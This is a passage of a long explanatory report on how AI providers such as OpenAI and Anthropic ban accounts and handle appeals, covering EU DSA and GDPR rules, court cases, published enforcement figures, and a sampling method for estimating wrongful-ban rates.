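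In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that it generally offers users an appeal when it terminates their accounts, and that "such appeals are reviewed by a human agent". In its cover letter for the 2025 report, OpenAI mentions human oversight only in general terms. That letter introduces separate data files, so the lack of a statement about human review of appeals doesn't show that the practice changed.

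Several users think no person read their appeals in 2026. Madbaron, the forum user who said OpenAI had restored everyone except people who had already lost an appeal, wrote that he appealed right away and got an automatic reply upholding the ban. He lives in the Baltics, so he is probably among the EU users the 2024 report describes. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, cucumberEl says every appeal against a June suspension got only an automated response.

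These reports can't show whether a person reviewed the appeals. An employee may read a case carefully and then send a standard reply, and OpenAI's staff told Madbaron that a specialised team had reviewed his case by hand. A very fast rejection would be better evidence of automation than a standard reply, because reading a long account history takes time, but neither user says when he appealed and when he heard back. People who win their appeals have little reason to post about it, so the forum posts don't show how common the problem is.

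The user with the custom GPTs has stronger evidence that something went wrong. He says OpenAI first told him that it had closed his account in error and would restore it. Two days later, with the account still closed, he received a message "upholding our decision to issue a warning". If he quotes it correctly, the message named the wrong penalty, which could be due to a careless employee or a software fault.

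OpenAI could answer the question from its own records, which should show who opened each appeal, when, and which conversations they read. Its answer could also give the time of the review and the reviewer's role in each decision. These details would be more informative than a sentence in an annual report.

Staff have been inconsistent about whether a rejection is final. They told Madbaron that support could not reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, they advised a user with an automated rejection to submit a "reappeal", and the user replied that the system wouldn't allow it. A provider has to close cases eventually, but it should reopen them when new evidence turns up, including evidence that its system was faulty.

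Social media users describe similar experiences. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) retells press reports about Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription, believing it would get her a human, but a chatbot closed her ticket. Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, also lost her appeal, but Meta restored her account and apologised after ABC News contacted the company, a kind of help few banned users can get.

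### The EU's rules on complaints

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms to run an internal complaint system. It applies to services that make users' material public, so it fits a store of custom GPTs much better than a private chat. Most small firms are exempt. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, users have at least six months to complain, and can do so electronically and free of charge. The company must handle complaints in a timely way, though the article sets no specific deadline, and must explain its decision and mention any further remedies.

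Suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the company may not leave it entirely to automated systems. A model may therefore summarise the case or recommend an outcome. The text does not specify how much the staff must do. An employee who approves 300 recommendations an hour has 12 seconds for each, which would be hard to call meaningful supervision.

The company must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the content broke no rule or that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". The second ground allows a person who committed a minor violation to contest a permanent ban.

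A complaint system also has to let people make their case. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's provisional view that Meta's process for users to challenge moderation decisions falls short of the law. The Commission objected that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. The engineer could not submit her contract through such a form.

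Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. They pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. The user can go to court at any stage.

Article 23 requires a platform to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones, but only after a warning and an assessment of the individual case. OpenAI says more loosely that misuse of its complaints process "may also result in action". An innocent user who appeals four times because she receives only form letters could reasonably worry that OpenAI will treat her appeals as misuse.

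### Automated decisions and the courts

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may help more users of AI products than the DSA does, because it applies whether or not a chat counts as hosted content. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person, in the words of a European Audiovisual Observatory summary of a Belgian ruling. Companies may still make such decisions when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly agreed, but they must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

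In a case about Uber, Dutch courts considered how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. Dutch courts also ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain an automated system that deducted money from drivers' earnings.

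In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. By the same reasoning, an AI provider might not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee confirm whatever the classifier suggests.

Danny Mekić's dispute with X shows how a user can obtain the evidence behind a restriction. In October 2023 he posted criticism of a European Commission proposal on child abuse material, and X's systems wrongly associated the post with child sexual exploitation. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that X hid his account from search suggestions and told him why only in January 2024. The court found that X's earlier replies had been too vague for Article 17 of the DSA.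 It also held that a clause letting X suspend a paid service at any time without a reason breached EU law on unfair contract terms. A European who pays for an AI subscription could try the same argument against a similarly broad clause.

In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) describes the ruling as the first award of damages under the DSA that he knows of. Mekić received US$1.87, the symbolic sum he had asked for.

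In a separate judgment, the court ordered X to give him the data behind the restriction. Pinsent Masons reports that this included the factors in the automated decision, any "reputation scores" and labels, and records from an internal system that tracks every moderation action on an account. X resisted, citing possible company secrets, and had provided only about 10% of the data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* reports that the appeal court ordered extensive access in April 2026, with a fine of €4,000 for each day X fails to comply. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) concludes that trade secrets are not a blanket ground for refusing such requests.

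A court in Ghent also ruled against Meta in a dispute over a hidden restriction. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* explains that Meta had not told the user that it made automated decisions about him, how they worked or what their consequences would be.

None of these cases concerns a company that sells access to an AI model, and applying them to one raises two difficulties. First, a freelancer who loses her main working tool could probably show a significant effect, but someone who used a free chatbot for recipes might not. Second, OpenAI says it typically identifies the violations behind its terminations through manual review, so a banned user might first have to prove that the review was symbolic, and she would need the provider's records to do so. Mekić first asked for his records in October 2023 and was still in court two and a half years later,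 which is far too slow for anyone whose work depends on the account.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

Social media companies and online shops reverse a large share of the decisions that users contest. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 30% of 165 million internal appeals led to a reversal. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the companies' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the companies had fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39%. This total is one blogger's compilation of self-reported figures.

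It also leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, for which Google disclosed no outcomes. Including them would put the overall rate between 28%, if Google rejected them all, and 56%, if it accepted them all.

Overturn rates vary so much between services that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of contested decisions, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. A shop may reinstate a product once the seller sends a missing document, whereas a video usually contains everything the reviewer needs. An AI provider could receive both kinds of appeal, since an appeal about authorised security work depends on documents and one about sexual content involving children does not. An overturn rate also isn't an error rate, and the same caution applies to the appeal totals Anthropic publishes.

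YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms issued for unfounded complaints. It may receive an unusual number of such complaints or be unusually strict, and either would be consistent with a low reversal rate.

### Winning by default

Outside bodies seem to side with users far more often. Maynard counts 7,770 out-of-court decisions in the same half-year, 85.5% of them against the platform. He suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that companies may review their own decisions too leniently. But many users win only because the platform sends nothing for the body to review.

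Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes about six social media services, reports these wins separately. When a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
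| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of cases, counting the defaults, which is close to Maynard's figure for all such bodies. They won 59% of the cases where the centre saw the content. That 59% includes both decisions to remove a user's content, of which the centre overturned 52%, and decisions to leave up reported content, of which it overturned 63%.

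The results are worse for banned users. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. The centre asks for the last item that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms sometimes say they can't find it or send only the text of the user's profile. An AI provider that bans people for patterns across many conversations would also have trouble supplying the evidence unless it saved the relevant messages when it made the decision.

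A default win often changes nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that people who went to another such body, the Berlin-based User Rights, ultimately got what they wanted 69% of the time with TikTok and less than 7% of the time with Meta. Three of the writers work for a company that sells moderation software and the others work for User Rights, so both groups have an interest in more companies taking part. Still, platforms lost 84.4% of all concluded proceedings but 72.1% of those in which User Rights examined the substance, which shows the effect of missing evidence.

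Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average and doesn't hear disputes about hacked accounts or child abuse material, which cause some of the most painful wrongful bans. It doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation, is now examining for the first time how Meta disables accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

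### What users consider fair

For *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision, which differed in who reviewed it, how, and how quickly. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a timely result. This was partly self-interest, since they associated the fairest process with the best chance of winning, but they also wanted someone to understand their situation fully.

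Offering an appeal may not be enough to make people feel fairly treated. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment in which participants had different ways to contest a moderation decision. None of the appeal designs made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In their appeals, people objected to the decision itself, the use of automation and the platform's inconsistency.

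The two results are compatible, because people can want a human to hear their appeal and still distrust a company that offers this. Participants in both studies had less at stake than someone who has lost three years of work. A provider shouldn't judge its appeals process by user satisfaction alone, since users can be satisfied with a polite reviewer who leaves a wrongful ban in place.

### Designing the review

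Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal, and should read the conversation and the user's explanation before seeing the classifier's score or the earlier verdict. Suppose 100 wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers working independently would misjudge ten of them. If reviewers repeat the first decision without much thought in half the cases, about 55 users stay banned. A new reviewer who follows the same overly strict internal guidance will repeat its mistakes, so she should also have the published policy in front of her. The engineer's case should go to someone who knows what an authorised penetration test looks like.

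The reviewer needs the full conversation, including any file that might have triggered the flag, the account's history, and whatever the user has submitted. She may also need evidence from outside the account. Contracts are easy to forge, so before restoring access to exploit work, she could ask the engineer's employer to confirm the contract from a company address.

Meeting a deadline costs money because the provider needs enough reviewers. If 1,000 people appeal each day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, it needs about 42 reviewers working six hours each. It could set shorter deadlines for paying customers whose businesses are suspended than for lapsed free accounts, but everyone should get a date. The provider also has to decide what happens when it misses a deadline. For a minor violation, it could restore access until someone has reviewed the case. Unlike an outside body's default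 decision, this would take effect at once, because the provider controls the account. Restoring access this way would be reckless if the provider had closed the account over weapons or child abuse material, so an overdue appeal in those cases should go to a senior reviewer instead.

When a user wins an appeal, the company should also reverse every penalty based on the mistake. Appeals Centre Europe handled a case from Romania in which TikTok had suspended an account over a post that broke no rule. The centre recommended restoring the post and removing the strike from the user's record, and TikTok did so. An AI provider has more to undo, such as stricter filters on the account, restrictions on linked accounts and a hold on the user's organisation. If a ban was based on three violations and an appeal cancels one, a reviewer should reconsider the ban even though the other two stand.

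Reversed decisions can also improve the classifier. Eder and colleagues suggest using them to adjust thresholds and train moderators. A provider should first record why it reversed each decision. If the classifier misread the conversation, the corrected label belongs in the training data. If the user proved with a contract that she had permission, the transcript still looks the same as an intruder's, and labelling it harmless would teach the classifier to let intruders through. The provider should mark her account as approved instead. Users don't appeal when they get the answer they wanted, so a classifier that learned only from successful appeals would become steadily more permissive. The training data also needs confirmed violations and cases that the classifier missed.

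## Publishing enforcement figures

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It also publishes how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. Percentages calculated from these three numbers aren't error rates, though they look like them.

### Anthropic's four reports

Anthropic's first ban figures cover the second half of 2024. The table shows all four sets of figures with the company's rounding, followed by three percentages calculated from them.

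| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned as share of appeals | Overturned as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

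The overturn rate stayed around 3% or 4% for three reports, then rose to nearly 11%. Rounding can't explain the rise, but timing makes the exact figure uncertain. Someone whose account closes in late June may appeal in July, and Anthropic does not say whether the overturned bans in a report belong to the appeals in the same report. This matters little when volumes are steady, but when bans rise eightfold, many appeals may still be undecided at the end of the period. If 50,000 of the 398,000 appeals were undecided, the overturn rate among decided appeals would be about 12%.

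The stated grounds for a ban have also changed. Anthropic cites only violations of its usage policy in the first two reports, then adds violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions in the third. The earlier totals may already have included bans on these added grounds, or the count may have widened, so the 2024 and 2026 figures may not be comparable. The last two reports describe the grounds in the same words. The next report will cover time both before and after 12 November, when Anthropic's policy began to allow bans on suspicion.

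### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

A ban counts as overturned only if the user appealed and the reviewer took her side. Getting from there to the number of wrongful bans takes two more figures:

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (a × s)

Here a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and s is the share of their appeals that succeed. The formula assumes that reviewers never reinstate anyone who broke the rules. Anthropic publishes neither figure, and it could not know a without checking bans that nobody appealed. Different guesses give very different results for the first half of 2026:

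| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Wrongful-ban rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 2.4 million | 21% |

All three rows fit the published totals. The last row assumes that wrongly banned users are no more likely to appeal than other banned users, which is probably too pessimistic, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But someone who used a free account for a few recipes may open another account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing, so the first row may be too optimistic.

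People who appeal are not typical of people who lose accounts. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 assumes in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) that most people who appeal are developers and other heavy users who depend on Claude for work. That is plausible, but a reseller with a hundred paying customers also has a lot to lose and can send a hundred appeals. An appeal rate of 3.5% could come from honest users who care about their accounts, persistent cheats, or both.

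Reviewers may also mistakenly uphold a wrongful ban, either because they follow the same overly strict guidance as the first reviewer or because an innocent user cannot prove that she had permission. They may also reinstate someone who admits breaking a rule and promises to stop, like the Antigravity user who removed his forbidden connection and asked for another chance. Such a reversal can be the right decision even if the original ban was not wrongful. So even 0.37% is not a firm minimum for the wrongful-ban rate, as it would be if Anthropic overturned bans only for error.

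The biggest difficulty is that the total combines very different kinds of bans. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million were fake accounts that fraudsters opened in bulk and never appealed. All the appeals would then come from the other 1.4 million users. Of those users, 28% would have appealed and 3% would have won, eight times the share calculated from the published totals. A content classifier could be wrongly banning many real customers while millions of easy, correct bans kept the combined percentage low.

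A lower overturn rate isn't necessarily better. A company could lower it by telling reviewers to reject more appeals, and a careful reviewer who finds other people's mistakes will raise it. By the European Commission's count, platforms reversed 30% of appealed decisions. For these reasons, that figure doesn't show that Anthropic's bans were three times as accurate as platform moderation. Many of the platform appeals also concerned single posts rather than bans.

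### Explaining the 2026 jump

新智元 sees the 11.4 million account closures as over-enforcement. It calculates that Anthropic closed more than 60,000 accounts a day, and it argues that appealing is almost pointless because nine in ten appeals fail. It concludes that the company would rather punish thousands of innocent people than let one offender go.

The failed appeals don't show that bans were wrong, because a fair reviewer would have rejected all 398,000 appeals if every ban had been correct. The last two reports provide better evidence of a problem. Between them, the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, but the share of all bans that were overturned tripled. This suggests that wrongful bans became more common, unless reviewers became more lenient or the mix of cases changed. It doesn't show whether the rate of wrongful bans was 1% or 20%.

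Another explanation is that Anthropic got better at finding fake accounts and resellers. Bans rose by almost 10 million between the two reports and appeals rose by 346,000, so the extra bans drew appeals at about the same rate as the earlier ones. If nearly all the extra bans had been of throwaway accounts, the number of appeals should have stayed much closer to 52,000. Appeals could still have risen if the new bans hit resellers with money at stake, or customers who had bought access from them and didn't know it was against the rules.

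Stricter enforcement by region would fit the appeals better, because a programmer in Moscow who loses an account he uses every day may well appeal and lose. Anthropic tightened its regional rules in September 2025 because firms from restricted countries, including China, were still getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). But this change was in force for almost four months of late 2025, when bans only doubled. It can't account for the jump unless Anthropic took months to enforce it or later extended its checks to many more individuals. It also doesn't explain the higher overturn rate, though location checks would raise that rate if they mistook travellers and VPN users for residents of unsupported countries.

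Growth in the number of accounts must explain part of the rise in bans, but the published page doesn't give account totals, so readers can't tell how much. If Anthropic had eight times as many accounts in 2026, each account's risk of being banned would not have changed.

Child abuse material explains almost none of it. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the same half-year. Even if each report had led to a separate ban, that would be about one ban in 760. These figures are more informative than the ban total, because Anthropic divides them by detection method: 12,614 came from matching known images, 2,018 from a classifier for new ones, and 193 concerned other kinds of exploitation such as grooming. (The three add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the total, and the page doesn't explain the difference.)

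Some banned customers evidently paid Anthropic a lot. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from the company's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that customers whose use broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This gives the company a financial reason to avoid needless bans. A few large resellers could account for most of the money, however, so the estimate doesn't show how much the millions of others paid, if anything.

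Anthropic would have to break down bans, appeals and overturned bans by reason and month to decide between these explanations. If over-enforcement of content rules caused the jump, content bans would have risen sharply and users would be winning many of their appeals against them. Most of the increase would appear under fake accounts or regional rules if those were the cause, and the content figures would be similar to those for 2025.

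At the late-2025 overturn rate, 398,000 appeals would have produced about 13,000 reversals, 29,000 fewer than Anthropic reported. The extra reversals could also have come from correcting one faulty rule in bulk. Monthly figures would test this, because those reversals would cluster in a few weeks and the rest of the year might look normal.

### What OpenAI publishes

For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC and 794 government requests for user data. Of those requests, 146 sought the content of conversations, 620 sought other records and 28 were emergency requests. The page gives no totals for bans or appeals. It links to the company's EU reports, which hold its other enforcement data.

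The EU reports cover fewer people and, at least in the 2024 edition, fewer reasons for a ban. OpenAI says that edition covers accounts terminated for "content-related violations of law or policy", which presumably excludes bans for reselling access or paying with a stolen card. Anthropic's worldwide total includes such bans, so a ratio of the two companies' figures would be meaningless.

In its cover letter for 2025, OpenAI explains several counting rules that readers need to interpret the accompanying spreadsheets. One is that it counts warnings as suspensions. If it warned 1,000 people and temporarily locked out 50, the spreadsheet would show 1,050 suspensions, 21 times the number of people locked out.

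OpenAI also counts every action separately, so disabling a shared link and closing the account over the same content counts as two actions. When a user reports content under one category and OpenAI finds that it broke a different rule, the report stays in the category the user chose. Someone comparing reports about violence with actions against violence could therefore wrongly conclude that OpenAI ignored complaints it had acted on under another category.

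OpenAI's response times can also mislead, because the figure for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' median times, not weighted by volume. If one subcategory had 900 reports with a median of one hour and another had ten with a median of 99 hours, the category would show 50 hours, although nearly everyone got an answer much faster.

The section on accuracy and possible error in OpenAI's 2024 report gives no error rate for account terminations. It says that internal experts regularly check the work of the staff who review violations. The only accuracy figure is for a new version of the classifier OpenAI uses to moderate GPTs, which improved by 42% on a score that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Without the starting score, readers can't tell how good the result is. A 42% improvement could take a classifier from 0.3 to 0.43 or from 0.5 to 0.71.

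### Reporting duties in the EU

The DSA requires online services to publish figures on their moderation at least once a year, and very large platforms and search engines must do so twice a year. Until recently each company chose its own format and categories, which made the figures difficult to compare. The European Commission's implementing regulation of November 2024 introduced a common, machine-readable template. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the template requires figures for each type of content, EU country and calendar month, and companies began collecting the data in July 2025.

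The first reports in the new format were due at the end of February 2026. The European Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that anyone can now easily compare how many decisions different platforms make about issues such as scams or the protection of minors. The reports' categories also match those in the DSA Transparency Database, the public collection of statements of reasons, so outsiders can check the reports against the database.

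The template suits chatbots less well. Anthropic says the format "is not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai" and that it filled in what it reasonably could. Its report for May to December 2025 includes, among other things, web addresses that its outside search provider blocked on its instructions. These blocks are moderation decisions. But no user lost an account or an answer to a prompt because of them, so adding them to bans would make the total larger and less useful.

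Anthropic calculated that its EU audience in the six months to October 2025 was well below the threshold for a very large service, so it reports once a year. ChatGPT's designation as a very large service will require OpenAI to report twice a year. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the new duties, including independent audits and data access for researchers, apply to ChatGPT's search function. An audit limited to search might not examine whether OpenAI was right to ban someone over a private conversation.

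When a company runs both a platform and a chatbot, its platform figures can be mistaken for chatbot figures. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers its very large platforms and search engine, and X describes enforcement against posts, direct messages and accounts that break the X Rules. Meta's precision figures are for Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft's examples of platforms under the DSA include a marketplace for Minecraft. None of these figures should be used for Gemini, Grok, Meta AI or Copilot, which have different rules and receive different material.

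### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of the fall may come from the new set of indicators, but the researchers also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group averaging 36. The index did not score Microsoft.

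One of the indicators measures whether a company discloses how it enforces its usage policies, and another measures whether it discloses enforcement statistics. The researchers report that OpenAI outscored Anthropic only on rewards for reporting flaws in its AI and on its data retention policy. Anthropic must therefore have done at least as well as OpenAI on both enforcement indicators. The overall score is a poor guide to disclosure about enforcement because it also covers matters such as training data and water use.

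Wan and colleagues dropped earlier indicators on whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals, to make room for the indicator on statistics and one on regional differences. Counting enforcement is worth encouraging, but dropping the two earlier indicators was a mistake. A company could now publish a large ban total, give banned users no explanation and hear no appeals without losing a point in this part of the index. The indicators also measure disclosure, so a company that publishes a high error rate should score higher than one that withholds a low one.

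### When a company's own figures disagree

Social media platforms report the same decisions twice, once as individual statements of reasons in the EU database and once as totals in their own reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for eight platforms in the second half of 2025. They collected 630 million statements and set them against the first reports in the common format. For decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, the two counts should match. Some of the results were:

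| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Facebook's counts are fairly close, but YouTube reported well over a hundred times as many decisions as it entered in the database. Snapchat did the reverse for actions that followed notices from the public, entering about 1.8 million in the database and reporting 2,961. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or systems produce the two records and interpret the rules differently. That seems more likely than concealment, since a company hiding its decisions would be unlikely to publish the larger number in its own report.

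The companies' accounts of their automation were also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked practically every statement as free of automation, which the researchers found implausible because nearly all the decisions came on the day the content appeared. These inconsistencies are a serious defect for users who want to know whether a person looked at their case.

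The template's accuracy figures are just as hard to use. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall. Its systems missed nearly half of the violations in whatever sample it used, but this barely affected the accuracy score because most content breaks no rule. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads. YouTube's systems are unlikely to miss 998 of every 1,000 violations in users' content, so the company probably defined recall differently for the two.

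TikTok claimed that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct, but in the template data that figure is its precision, and its accuracy is 91.8%. Its recall is 93.8%, the same as the share of violating content that TikTok said its systems handled without human review. If the company entered that share as recall, the figure doesn't account for violations that neither its systems nor its staff found. The match may be a coincidence, but a definition printed beside the number would show whether it is.

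Even user counts can be wrong. YouTube's figure for the Netherlands was 47 million monthly users, in a country of 18 million people. If a provider divided its bans by an inflated count of accounts, the resulting ban rate would be too low.

The mismatched counts of decisions came to light because two records existed. Publishing individual decisions also lets outsiders learn things that totals can't show. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of the database, found that platforms applied 99% of their moderation decisions across the whole EU and its associated countries. Outsiders can only check the arithmetic in Anthropic's ban figures.

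An AI provider can get some of this benefit without publishing a record of every ban. If it numbers each ban notice and generates its public totals from the same log, an auditor can compare the notices with the totals. It should not copy the database's categories, though, because they describe bans badly. Meta files more than three-quarters of its statements under the content type "other", and all of these concern accounts.

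Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of terms such as "automated", permission to extend the template where a service doesn't fit it, and automatic checks before publication. Permission to extend the template would help Anthropic most, since it could then report bans without forcing them into a template designed for posts. Automatic checks would catch missing fields and totals that don't add up, but not a warning filed under "suspension", because the file would still be valid.

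### Figures a useful report would contain

Some improvements to published figures would take little work, such as counting duplicate appeals separately. The *Appeals by Reporters* page from Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, divides users' appeals into 3,488 approved, 3,935 rejected and 865 duplicates, so readers can calculate the approval rate with duplicates (42%) or without them (47%). Anthropic does not say whether its 398,000 appeals include repeats from the same user, though its software could presumably count them.

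For each half-year, an AI provider could publish:

- bans for each reason, with content violations, fake accounts, payment fraud, unsupported regions and suspected minors on separate lines, and the number of active accounts beside them
- warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures as separate totals
- the share of bans that a person reviewed before they took effect
- appeals against that period's bans, by reason: filed, duplicate, still waiting, rejected and overturned, with the median wait
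- why each overturned ban fell: a mistake, new evidence from the user, or a second chance for someone who did break the rule
- bans that the provider reversed without an appeal, including bulk corrections after a fault
- an estimate of the wrongful-ban rate from a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed, with its margin of error
- any change in what the provider counts, with the previous period's figures recalculated to match

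## Checking enforcement against the policy by sampling

A provider can estimate its wrongful-ban rate by having people recheck a random sample of bans, whether or not the users appealed. Successful appeals give only a minimum for the number of mistakes, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison explain in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a theoretical paper from Meta.

### Rechecking a sample of bans

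The procedure has six steps:

1. List every ban from the period, including those since reversed, and have a computer pick cases at random.
2. Remove the classifier's score, the stated reason and the outcome from each file, and mix in files on accounts that the system flagged but did not ban.
3. Give each file to two trained reviewers, who work separately and apply only the published policy.
4. Record every disagreement before anyone discusses it.
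5. Have a third reviewer settle the disagreements.
6. Report the share of unjustified bans with a 95% interval, and the number of disagreements beside it.

The extra files in step 2 don't count towards the result. Without them, reviewers would know that every file came from a banned account, so hiding the outcome would be pointless.

"Only the published policy" rules out internal guidance, which may be stricter, and any clause that lets the provider ban people on suspicion. Reviewers also need to be able to answer "can't tell", since the security engineer's file won't include her contract. The provider should report these cases separately, because counting them as justified would hide mistakes and counting them as wrongful would overstate the number of mistakes.

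Here is an invented example. A provider bans 1 million accounts, rechecks 400 of them and finds 24 bans unjustified, or 6%. Another 400 would give a slightly different result, so the provider needs an interval. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found (0.06), n is the sample size (400) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 4.1% to 8.8%, or roughly 41,000 to 88,000 wrongful bans. The estimate would be the same if only 500 users had won their appeals.

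A simpler textbook formula gives an interval of 3.7% to 8.3%, but its intervals tend to be too narrow when errors are rare. Agarwal and colleagues warn about this problem in moderation systems with precision near 99%.

The width of the interval depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of bans, so Anthropic could use 400 cases to estimate the error rate among its 11.4 million bans nearly as precisely as in the example. Checking 1,600 cases and finding the same 6% would narrow the interval to between 4.9% and 7.3%. If reviewers found no mistakes among 400 cases, the true rate could still be almost 1%, or about 9,500 wrongful bans in the example. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on every file, 400 files take 400 hours, about ten weeks' work for one person.

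The provider should also sample each kind of ban separately, because easy bans of fake accounts can hide mistakes in the rest. Suppose 900,000 of the million bans were for fake accounts and 100,000 were for content. A random sample of 400 bans would include only about 40 content bans, so the provider could check 200 of each kind instead. If 2 of the fake-account bans (1%) and 30 of the content bans (15%) were unjustified, the estimated overall error rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15%, or 2.4%.

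The same procedure works for blocks, but reviewers should check both whether each blocked request broke the policy and whether it belonged to a category the provider meant to block. With both answers, they can tell the classifier's mistakes from instructions that are stricter than the policy.

Overturned decisions can still show that a company has broken a promise. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform commits in advance to a target of no more than 3% wrongful removals. It removes 1 million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. The target allows only 30,000 errors, so the platform has missed it regardless of what a sample of the other removals would show. This conclusion fails only if more than about 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than platform error, such as new evidence from users.

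### Looking for missed violations

To find what a classifier missed, reviewers have to look at conversations it did not flag. If 1 in 10,000 of these breaks a rule, a simple random sample of 10,000 will contain one violation on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

The provider can find more violations by sampling heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a similar method that Pinterest, their employer, uses every day. An item's chance of selection rises with its risk score and its number of views. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

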